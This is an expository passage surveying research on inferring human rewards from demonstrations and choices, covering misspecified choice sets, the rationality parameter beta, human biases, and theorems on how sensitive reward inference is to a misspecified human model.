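A theorem explains how errors can cancel when the human is able to show the best option. Let $R(C, c)$ be the true return that a robot achieves if it interprets the feedback $c$ as a choice from the set $C$. Suppose the human would choose the same $c$ from either of two sets, $C_x$ and $C_y$. If $C_x$ is her real set and the robot assumes $C_y$, the regret is

$$\text{Regret}(C_x, C_y) = R(C_x, c) - R(C_y, c) = -\text{Regret}(C_y, C_x).$$

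Swapping the real and assumed sets therefore reverses the sign of the regret. If both orders are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. The theorem also requires the robot to keep $\beta$ fixed and to maximise expected reward under its posterior.

Swapping the sets in an A1 case gives an A2 case, so the mean regrets of these two classes are equal and opposite, and cancel only if we pool the classes. The theorem doesn't imply that either mean is small. An A3 case remains A3 after a swap, so the expected regret in that class is zero when both orders are equally likely. The theorem doesn't cover classes B2 and B3, where the human would have chosen differently with the robot's set.

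Zero expected regret means that lucky gains in some cases offset the harm in others, and this holds only if the designer is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate what a person could have demonstrated. Robot designers usually overestimate it, because they assume that a person could have demonstrated anything the robot can do.

### When the demonstration looks like the worst option

Freedman and colleagues trace the disasters in B3 to cases where the human's choice is the worst trajectory in the robot's set. In their example, the human dislikes both lava and long journeys. She has two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. A B2 robot's set contains both of her paths and a few better ones. The robot correctly infers that she dislikes lava, but it wrongly infers that she likes long journeys because it assumes she passed over shorter paths with the same amount of lava. A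 B3 robot's set lacks her other path, and the alternatives in it are all shorter and cross less lava. Her path is the longest in this set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes both lava and long journeys.

The worse path she rejected only partly protects the B2 robot from getting both weights wrong. In the coffee example, the robot that allows any amount of spilling is in class B2. Its set includes the completely spilled cup she avoided, but it gives "level" only 0.12 because three better options outweigh one worse one. If its set contained only a perfectly level cup and the three-quarters spill, it would be in class B3 and would give "level" 0.05.

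### Assuming less than the person can do

Jonnavittula and Losey conclude that a robot should underestimate what people can demonstrate. They first analyse a person who always chooses the best trajectory available to her, and they assume that no two trajectories tie. The likelihood of her demonstration is 1 under any reward that makes it the best of the trajectories the robot assumes she can demonstrate, and 0 under every other reward.

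Adding trajectories to the set the robot thinks the demonstrator could choose from can change a reward's likelihood from 1 to 0, but never from 0 to 1. A robot that overestimates her options therefore keeps the same rewards as one that knows her real options, or fewer. A robot that underestimates them keeps the same rewards, or more. Equating fewer surviving rewards with greater confidence requires a roughly even prior, because ruling out one very probable reward and keeping two improbable ones would make a robot less sure.

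In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the set of available trajectories can rule out the true reward and become certain of a false one, while a robot that underestimates it can end up with a set that contains only the demonstration. The demonstration is then equally likely under every reward, so the posterior equals the prior, as in the last row of the table for the coffee example.

To do better than that, the robot needs some alternatives. Waiting for the person to demonstrate them would take too long, because someone teaching a task avoids her bad options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if her only options are tilting the cup and turning it over, and turning it over is worse by 1, then at $\beta = 5$ she has at most a 29% chance of turning it over at least once in 50 demonstrations.

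Their algorithm generates alternatives from each demonstration $\xi$. It assumes that the person could also have shown something similar or simpler, and produces three kinds of variant:

- **Noisy.** Bend the trajectory at random, as if her hand had slipped.
- **Sparser.** Find the joystick inputs $U$ that minimise $\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2$, where $g(U)$ is the trajectory that the inputs produce. The first term keeps the result close to the demonstration, and the second penalises the total amount of input.
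- **Steadier.** Replace the second term with $\lambda \sum_t \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2$, which penalises changes from one input to the next.

The robot adds these variants to the demonstrations and uses the combined set in the normaliser. In the coffee task, careless or lazy versions of her movement would spill more than she did, so her demonstration looks like an effort to keep the cup level.

The method depends on the variants being worse by the person's own standards. If a slip were as likely to spill a quarter less of the coffee as a quarter more, the set would contain spills of a half, three quarters and everything. The two rewards would then explain the demonstration equally well, and the robot would learn nothing. Sparser and steadier inputs should help, since less effort seldom gives a better result. But they could also mislead the robot if a person makes many joystick movements only because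 the interface requires them. Her path would then be more roundabout than its simpler variants, and the robot might infer that she likes roundabout paths.

### Tests with limited demonstrators

Jonnavittula and Losey simulated people with several kinds of limit. One could see only a short distance while steering around lava. Others were limited in how often they could change their input while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and another had to guide three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. The algorithm generally inferred the true reward from these flawed demonstrations. Compared with a robot that knew the real choice set, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed people could provide any demonstration, was more confident, and the robots with small sets were less confident. These patterns held for simulated people with a range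 of values of $\beta$, not just for the perfect chooser assumed in the proofs.

They then asked ten students to steer a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. One task was to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle that the arm had to rotate around, but the joystick controlled only the hand's position. Another was to stack a marker while the system added random movements. The third was to carry coffee when moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. Each person gave three to five demonstrations per task. The full algorithm inferred more accurate weights, and produced motion that lost less reward, than either standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning or a version that used only noisy variants. Participants also rated it higher in a survey.

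The researchers designed all three tasks so that nobody could demonstrate the desired behaviour. The study therefore supports small choice sets for people with such limits, but it couldn't show the disadvantage of a small set when a person can demonstrate exactly what she wants. The researchers also acknowledge that the settings for generating variants need tuning, perhaps separately for each environment.

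A later method from the same laboratory no longer requires the robot to know in advance which features matter. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks to score whatever the person did above nearby trajectories. They do this for both full demonstrations and corrections of part of a motion, with the same assumption that the alternatives are worse.

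### Which error causes overconfidence

The two papers appear to contradict each other. Freedman and colleagues found that robots that assumed too large a set of alternatives were usually underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey proved, and observed in simulations, that such robots are overconfident. The difference between a perfect chooser and a noisy one explains part of this.

With the noisy-rational formula, adding an option to the choice set never rules out a reward. It multiplies the likelihood under each reward by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the new option's probability under that reward in the enlarged set. Confidence rises if the new option is less probable under the leading reward than under its rivals, and usually falls if it is more probable. For example, the onlooker became more confident after adding the road to the cyclist's options.

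Suppose options A, B and C score 0, −1 and 1 under the first reward and 0, 1 and −1 under the second. The person chooses A, and $\beta = 1$. If the robot thinks that only A and B were available, the likelihoods of this choice are $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$ and $1/(1 + e) = 0.27$, so with equal priors the first reward has a probability of 0.73. If the robot includes C, both normalisers equal $1 + e + e^{-1} = 4.09$, and the probability falls to 0.50. Someone with the first reward would probably have chosen C, so her choice of A no longer favours that reward.

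The proof for a perfect chooser doesn't cover this case. With C in the set, A is not the best option under either reward, so both likelihoods are zero and the posterior is undefined. The argument that a larger set increases confidence holds only if at least one candidate reward still makes the demonstration the best option.

In that example, someone with the first reward could not have shown her best option, C. Confidence can also fall when her best option is available. Suppose C scores −0.1 under the first reward instead of 1, so A is still the best option, but only narrowly. Adding C then lowers the probability of the first reward from 0.73 to 0.64, because a noisy chooser with this reward would often have taken C. A perfect chooser would never take C, so adding it changes nothing for her. Such near-ties may explain why class A2 was underconfident, since the sets there contained only trajectories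 that are optimal for some reward.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because overestimating caused overconfidence in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations with noisy choosers too. It also matters how far the person falls short of the best option. Return to the coffee, with a robot that believes any amount of spilling was possible, and vary the least that the woman is able to spill:

| Least she can spill | "Level", if the robot knows her real options | "Level", if the robot assumes any amount |
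|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Half | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 0.12 |

All three rows show the same kind of error, B2. In the first two, the robot is less confident than it should be. In the third, it puts 0.88 on the wrong reward, which is more confidence than the 0.73 a correctly informed robot would put on the right one. Mild limits therefore produce underconfidence, as in most of the random B2 cases, and severe limits produce a confident mistake. Jonnavittula and Losey deliberately studied people with severe limits.

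### Large sets or small ones

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of alternatives, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey suggest erring towards a small one. Freedman and colleagues' reason is that a large set makes the mild class A2 more likely and the dangerous class B3 less likely.

The benefit that the first paper found in A2, a mean regret of −0.04, is well within the noise, given a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases. A large set also leads to B2 whenever the person couldn't show the best option, and the mean regret there was 0.23. If the person chooses perfectly, a small set that lies entirely inside her real one can lead only to A1, where the mean regret was 0.04. The first paper's figures are therefore compatible with the second paper's advice, provided the robot can keep its small set within what the person can do.

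Small sets become risky under that condition. If the robot includes one excellent trajectory that she couldn't produce and leaves out the poor ones she avoided, the error becomes B3. This is how a set with just the level cup and the three-quarters spill gave "level" a probability of 0.05. Generating variants of her demonstration makes this mistake less likely than drawing alternatives from everything the robot can do.

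By contrast, a skilled demonstrator with a good interface really does have a large choice set, and the trajectories she did not choose contain most of the information in her demonstration. A robot that compares her demonstration only with clumsier attempts would lose that information.

### Leaving the choice set open

A learner can avoid committing to one choice set. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person chose from at least $\kappa$ of the $n$ feasible options. Someone who takes the best of $\kappa$ or more options gets one of her $n - \kappa + 1$ favourites, whichever options she had. The method keeps every model of preferences compatible with this, and it allows preferences and choice sets to be related in any way.

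The drawback is a weaker conclusion. With five possible amounts of spilled coffee and $\kappa = 2$, the demonstration only has to be among the best four. It meets this requirement under both rewards, so the robot learns nothing from it. Setting $\kappa = 4$ requires the demonstration to be among the best two, which rules out "level" and keeps "spill". That conclusion is wrong because the woman had only two options, and the assumption that her choice was among the best two of five was false.

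A Bayesian learner can instead put a prior on the choice set and average over it. In the table, the robot gives the listed sets equal prior probability and treats her set as fixed across demonstrations.

| Choice sets that the robot considers | "Level" after one demonstration | "Level" after five |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| Any amount, or three quarters and above | 0.60 | 0.99 |
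| Any amount, three quarters and above, or three quarters and below | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Adding her real set to the list corrects the error, and repeated demonstrations now help. Someone who wanted to spill and could spill any amount would usually have emptied the cup, so five spills of exactly three quarters suggest a limit. The last row adds the possibility that she can't tip the cup all the way. The robot is then much less sure, because the same demonstrations could come from someone who wants to spill and falls short. Constraint inference can also confuse what a person dislikes with what she can't do.

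Another option is to infer nothing from what the person didn't do. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study demonstrations given through an interface that allows only some of the robot's actions, and which ones may be unknown to the robot. Their method ignores the demonstrated actions and learns only how close each state is to the goal. It trains a network to output $\delta^{T-t}$ for the state at step $t$ of a $T$-step demonstration, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1, and rewards the robot for increasing this number. For states the person never visited, it interpolates between the confident estimates before and after them on the robot's own path. This lets the robot find shortcuts that the person couldn't demonstrate.

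Li and colleagues collected demonstrations on a real robot arm with a joystick that moves one axis at a time. A robot that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object, and one that used their method took 12. But they limit their claim to tasks with a clear goal state, and their method assumes that the demonstrator reaches it by an inefficient route. It wouldn't solve the coffee problem because the cup arrives tilted in every demonstration, and the network would learn to treat a tilted cup near the destination as progress.

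Records can also omit the reason an option was unattractive at the time. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that data from settings such as hospitals may leave out things the decision-maker saw. These omissions can make near-optimal actions look poor and lead to misleading inferred rewards. They compute the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. For example, if the cyclist avoids the park after reading a notice that the gate is locked, adding the notice to the record explains her detour without assuming that she dislikes parks.

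It may be simplest for the robot to ask the person. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could look for implausible combinations of choice set and feedback and check its assumed set with the person. It could also ask for a pairwise comparison, because it then knows the choice set for certain. The robot arm can carry the cup level, though the woman can't make it do so with the joystick. Suppose the robot that wrongly gives "level" a probability of 0.12 shows her a level carry next to her own demonstration, and she prefers the level one. At $\beta = 1$, this answer is 20 times as probable under "level" as under "spill", so it raises the probability of "level" to 0.73.

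## When people do not choose as the model says

A learner given the exact options a person had can still infer her reward incorrectly if she doesn't choose by the noisy-rational formula. This can happen even when she makes no mistake. Suppose one path goes left around a pond, two almost identical paths go right, and all three have the same reward. The formula gives each path a probability of one third, so it predicts she will go right two-thirds of the time. But if she thinks of the choice as left or right, she will go right half the time.

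Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. So if a second right-hand path opens that is nearly identical to the first, the model predicts that the left path and the original right-hand path will lose the same proportion of their probability. The new path should instead draw mainly from the path it resembles.

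Every copy adds a full term to the normaliser, which distorts what the learner infers. Suppose the learner considers two rewards at $\beta = 1$, one favouring the right side by 1 and the other favouring the left side by 1. If the rider chooses only between the two sides, one ride should raise the probability of the matching reward from 0.50 to 0.73, however many copies there are.

| Identical paths on the right | "Prefers right" after she goes right | "Prefers left" after she goes left |
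|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

With ten copies of the right-hand option, the observer learns almost nothing from a ride to the right, but sees a ride to the left as a rejection of ten separate options.

### Sharing the score among similar trajectories

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's score by the density of trajectories around it:

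$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}.$$

The similarity $s$ is highest for two trajectories with the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. If we scale it so that identical trajectories have a similarity of 1, the left path at the pond has a density of 1 and each right-hand path has a density of 2. The scores become 1, ½ and ½, so the left path gets half the probability. If the right-hand paths have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other, their densities are 1.5 and the left path's probability is 0.43.

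The width of the bell curve determines which trajectories count as similar. The paper's printed rule for choosing the width includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which would push the width to zero and reduce LESS to the ordinary model. Leaving out this self-similarity, as is usual in density estimation, avoids the problem.

To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant picked a path around an obstacle in a grid. The control group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw one good path on the left and three on the right, and 41% went left. Given the control group's preferences, the noisy-rational formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicts 47.5%.

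The researchers report that the result differs significantly from the formula's prediction but not from LESS's. However, their test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups, the p-value for the difference from the formula's prediction rises from about 0.01 to about 0.08. The study is therefore some evidence for LESS, but it does not rule out the ordinary model.

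In a second study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers inferred each person's reward repeatedly, using different random samples of alternatives in the normaliser. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the ordinary model with 10 to 100 alternatives, but not with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its answer every time. If so, its consistency doesn't indicate accuracy. The study couldn't measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

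LESS also needs a similarity measure that reflects the differences people notice. If the robot's measure rates the two right-hand paths as alike but one has a view that matters to the rider, LESS wrongly treats them as copies.

### Setting β too high or too low

The rationality parameter $\beta$ is the only part of the formula that allows for error, so a wrong value changes how the learner interprets every mistake. Over her ten evenings, the cyclist rode through the park five times, along the canal three times and on the road twice. The onlooker considers three possible weights on car-free kilometres: 1 (she likes them), 0 (she is indifferent) and −1 (she dislikes them). Suppose her true weight is 1 and her true $\beta$ is 0.47.

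| Assumed β | Likes them | Indifferent | Dislikes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.47 (true) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| 5 | less than 0.0001 | 1.00 | less than 0.0001 |

If the onlooker assumes too low a $\beta$, the posterior is vague but still favours the truth. If the assumed $\beta$ is far too high, the onlooker becomes certain that the rider is indifferent to car-free paths, because someone who liked them and chose that carefully would never have taken the road twice.

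Ghosal and colleagues prove part of this pattern. If a choice falls short of the person's best option by $d$, its likelihood under her true reward is at most $e^{-\beta d}$, which shrinks as the assumed $\beta$ grows. They recommend erring towards a low $\beta$. They also claim that if the person never errs, her true reward has the highest likelihood for every $\beta$, but this is false, and their proof leaves out the normaliser. At $\beta = 1$, the model gives a rider whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 a probability of 0.67 of taking the park, but rewards of 2, 0 and 0 raise this to 0.79. If she always takes the park, the false rewards therefore have a higher likelihood than the true ones. The advice has stronger support from their simulations, where underestimating $\beta$ did much less harm than overestimating it.

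To estimate $\beta$, they give the person a known reward $r$ to pursue and choose the value that makes her feedback most probable:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\max_\beta \Big[\beta\, r(c) - \log \sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))\Big],$$

where $c$ is what she chose and $c'$ runs over everything she could have chosen. This is feature matching again, with the reward known and $\beta$ unknown. If someone asks the cyclist to collect 2 points for the park, 1 for the canal and 0 for the road, and she averages 1.3, the estimate is 0.47.

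Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate $\beta$ to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Simulated people gave five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then five more for an unknown reward. For noisy-rational people, the fitted values worked nearly as well as the true ones, and much better than a default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy.

The value of $\beta$ that a learner assumes also affects which type of feedback it requests. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A learner that assumed 1 for all three requested the wrong types, and correcting $\beta$ was particularly important when choosing which feedback to request. In another simulation, the default was too high for every type and demonstrations were the most reliable. There, using the right $\beta$ mattered more for interpreting the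 feedback than for choosing it.

A test with seven people gave similar results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the researchers fitted $\beta$ on four of the rewards before inferring the fifth. Fitting $\beta$ helped with demonstrations and made little difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner chose the type of feedback. The researchers had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study shows that fitting can correct for a bad interface, but not how often that correction is needed with real interfaces.

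Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between outputs, also usually fixes a single $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting $\beta$ to counter cognitive biases.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People often make the same mistake repeatedly, and a larger allowance for random noise doesn't correct that.

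Suppose the cyclist can go home over a hill or along a flat road. The hill route starts with a pleasant lane worth 1 and ends with a climb worth −3, while the flat road is worth 0. At $\beta = 1$, a rider who plans the whole trip takes the hill 12% of the time, while one who looks only at the next street takes it 73% of the time. If the onlooker knows the lane's value but assumes full planning, the onlooker will infer from the second rider's choices that the hill route is worth 1 in total and the climb 0, and will become more certain of this after seeing more rides. Lowering the assumed $\beta$ to 0.5 makes the error worse, because the onlooker then infers that the route is worth 2 and the climb 1, as if the rider enjoyed climbing.

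An onlooker who knows that she looks only one street ahead can recover the lane's value exactly, but learns nothing about the climb because it never affected her choices. The onlooker could recover only the route's total of −2 from a full planner's choices. Knowing that someone is short-sighted can therefore let an onlooker separate values that are combined in a good planner's choices. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that irrationality sometimes hinders and sometimes helps a learner that models it correctly. Wrongly assuming noisy-rational choice did far more damage than any differences between the kinds of irrationality.

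Fitting $\beta$ is a partial remedy. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who judged an experience by its most intense moment, or who were too optimistic about chance events. Compared with the default, a fitted $\beta$ reduced the loss for the first two biases but not for optimism, and a learner that knew the bias often did much better still. With optimism, the best-fitting $\beta$ varied widely from one reward to another, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't transfer. With extreme short-sightedness, the formula could reproduce the behaviour well with almost any reward.

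False beliefs cause similar trouble. The cyclist might avoid the park because she wrongly thinks the gate is locked. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a reviewer who overlooks a vulnerability in code. If the learner has an accurate model of how the reviewer forms her beliefs, it can sometimes still infer what she values from her feedback.

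Someone who is still learning the task has another kind of false belief. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the noisy-rational formula describes limited reasoning poorly, since a person could follow it exactly only if she knew the exact value of every action. The paper proves that if we assume only that the person's average regret goes to zero as she learns, we can infer from her behaviour which action she prefers in each state but, in general, nothing more about her preferences.

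### A reward and a planner cannot be read from behaviour alone

All these corrections require the learner to know what kind of mistake the person makes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the learner cannot infer both her mistakes and her reward from her behaviour, however much of it there is, without further assumptions.

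They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, $p$. A person is then a pair $(p, R)$, and her policy is $\pi = p(R)$. Many pairs produce the same policy. If the cyclist always rides through the park, all of these fit:

| Her planner | Her reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | She likes the park |
| Picks the worst action | She dislikes the park |
| Takes the park whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
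| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else |

Every reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output her policy $\pi$. For any policy a machine adopts on her behalf, some reward that fits her behaviour gives that policy at least half the worst possible loss. Watching her in other cities doesn't show whether she seeks what she likes or what she dislikes, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves her behaviour unchanged everywhere.

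The usual response to such a result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Adding a short instruction to the program for the simplest planner-reward pair that fits her behaviour, telling it to apply the planner to the reward, gives a program for her policy. Another short instruction turns that policy into the planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction.

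They also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is considerably longer than the empty one, because it has to specify where she errs and by how much. They support this with examples. People's willingness to pay for goods shifts after they see an irrelevant number, and the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

A "slightly longer" program can be much less probable in a Bayesian calculation. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, so the argument doesn't show that the true reward and its reverse are equally probable. But the programming language determines which of them is shorter, and further observations can't change the odds between them because both predict the same behaviour. A preference for shorter programs can therefore make one reward much more probable than the other without giving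 any reason to trust that result.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. The noisy-rational model already contains one, that $\beta$ is positive. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so without this assumption the onlooker couldn't infer that the cyclist likes the park.

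That assumption is hard to dispute, but more detailed ones are less certain. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that these judgements differ between cultures and individuals, and that people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Asking the person directly doesn't settle the matter, because the answers are also behaviour and can depend on the order of the questions.

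Calibration on known rewards is more informative than passive observation, because when the reward is known, a person's behaviour shows how they plan for it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that learned models of behaviour in this way. This method still assumes that people err in the same way when they pursue their own goals. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) models a user interacting with an AI system and proves that, in this model, observation alone can't identify confirmation bias but a series of interactions with zero reward can. Its tests use simulated users, so whether this works with people is unknown.

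### How wrong the human model can be

Normative assumptions rule out most of the absurd explanations, but the resulting model of the person will still be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward leads to the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

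| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | No error tolerated | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Noisy-rational choice with $Q^*$ | If she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |

Suppose the cyclist takes her best route 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, whatever their rewards. The noisy-rational learner identifies her best route but wrongly infers that the other two are equally good. The short-sighted rider who usually takes the hill is outside the tolerated class, because the route she takes most often is not her best.

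With unlimited data and rewards of any size, a wrong $\beta$ changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not how they rank policies. Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong $\beta$ does harm, but their learner had little data and a limited list of rewards. Likewise, the onlooker in the table of the cyclist's ten evenings settled on indifference because the list had no smaller positive weight.

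None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that nearly correct values do not guarantee nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate had expected otherwise in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing potential shaping, redistribution of reward between next states, and differences in scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. The distance between the true and inferred rewards can reach at least 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

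Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the onlooker assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the cyclist uses 0.95. Adding 90 for entering the park and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later changes nothing at 0.9, since $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, so the onlooker can't tell whether to include these amounts. At 0.95 they add up to −5, which outweighs the park's original advantage of about 3 over the road. A prior that makes rewards of 100 improbable would reduce this danger, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help if the true one remains among them.

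They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies almost in reverse. This occurs when the person is close to indifferent. At $\beta = 1$, a rider who prefers the park by 0.004 takes it 50.1% of the time, and one who prefers the road by 0.004 takes the park 49.9% of the time. Their distance measure ignores scale, so it treats these two riders as opposites. If a rider really cares so little, inferring the wrong preference does her almost no harm. The harm could be large if her choices are nearly random because the task is difficult.

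Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a similar warning in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. For any data set with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person is far more likely than under the assumed model to take exactly the recorded actions, but not actions even slightly different. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

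The positive result assumes that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some amount $c$ in every direction. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. A more accurate model of the person therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the error.

The two groups' theorems are compatible because the curvature assumption excludes the cases that worry Skalse and Abate. Potential shaping doesn't change the likelihood at all, so in that direction the curvature is zero and the bound doesn't apply. The curvature can also be nonzero but very small. For the cyclist's weight on car-free kilometres at $\beta = 1$, the curvature is 0.60 per ride at a weight of 0.47 but only 0.007 at a weight of 5, which raises the multiplier $2/c$ from about 3 to nearly 300.

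Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3. A divergence that large would mean the person's actions were typically about 1,400 times as probable under her real policy as under the model.

Their experiments show a much milder relationship, with small differences in behaviour leading to small errors in the reward. The demonstrators were short-sighted, had false beliefs about the controls, or were incompletely trained, and they acted in simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learner could not confuse one combination of rewards with another.

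They also recorded landing attempts by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings and used it as the demonstrator. When they moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell. This is evidence that a realistic bias need not ruin the inference. However, each step improved the model by design, because the researchers could mix in the demonstrator's own policy. Someone who adds a theory of short-sightedness or false belief to a model of real people doesn't have that policy to copy, and the change could make the model worse.
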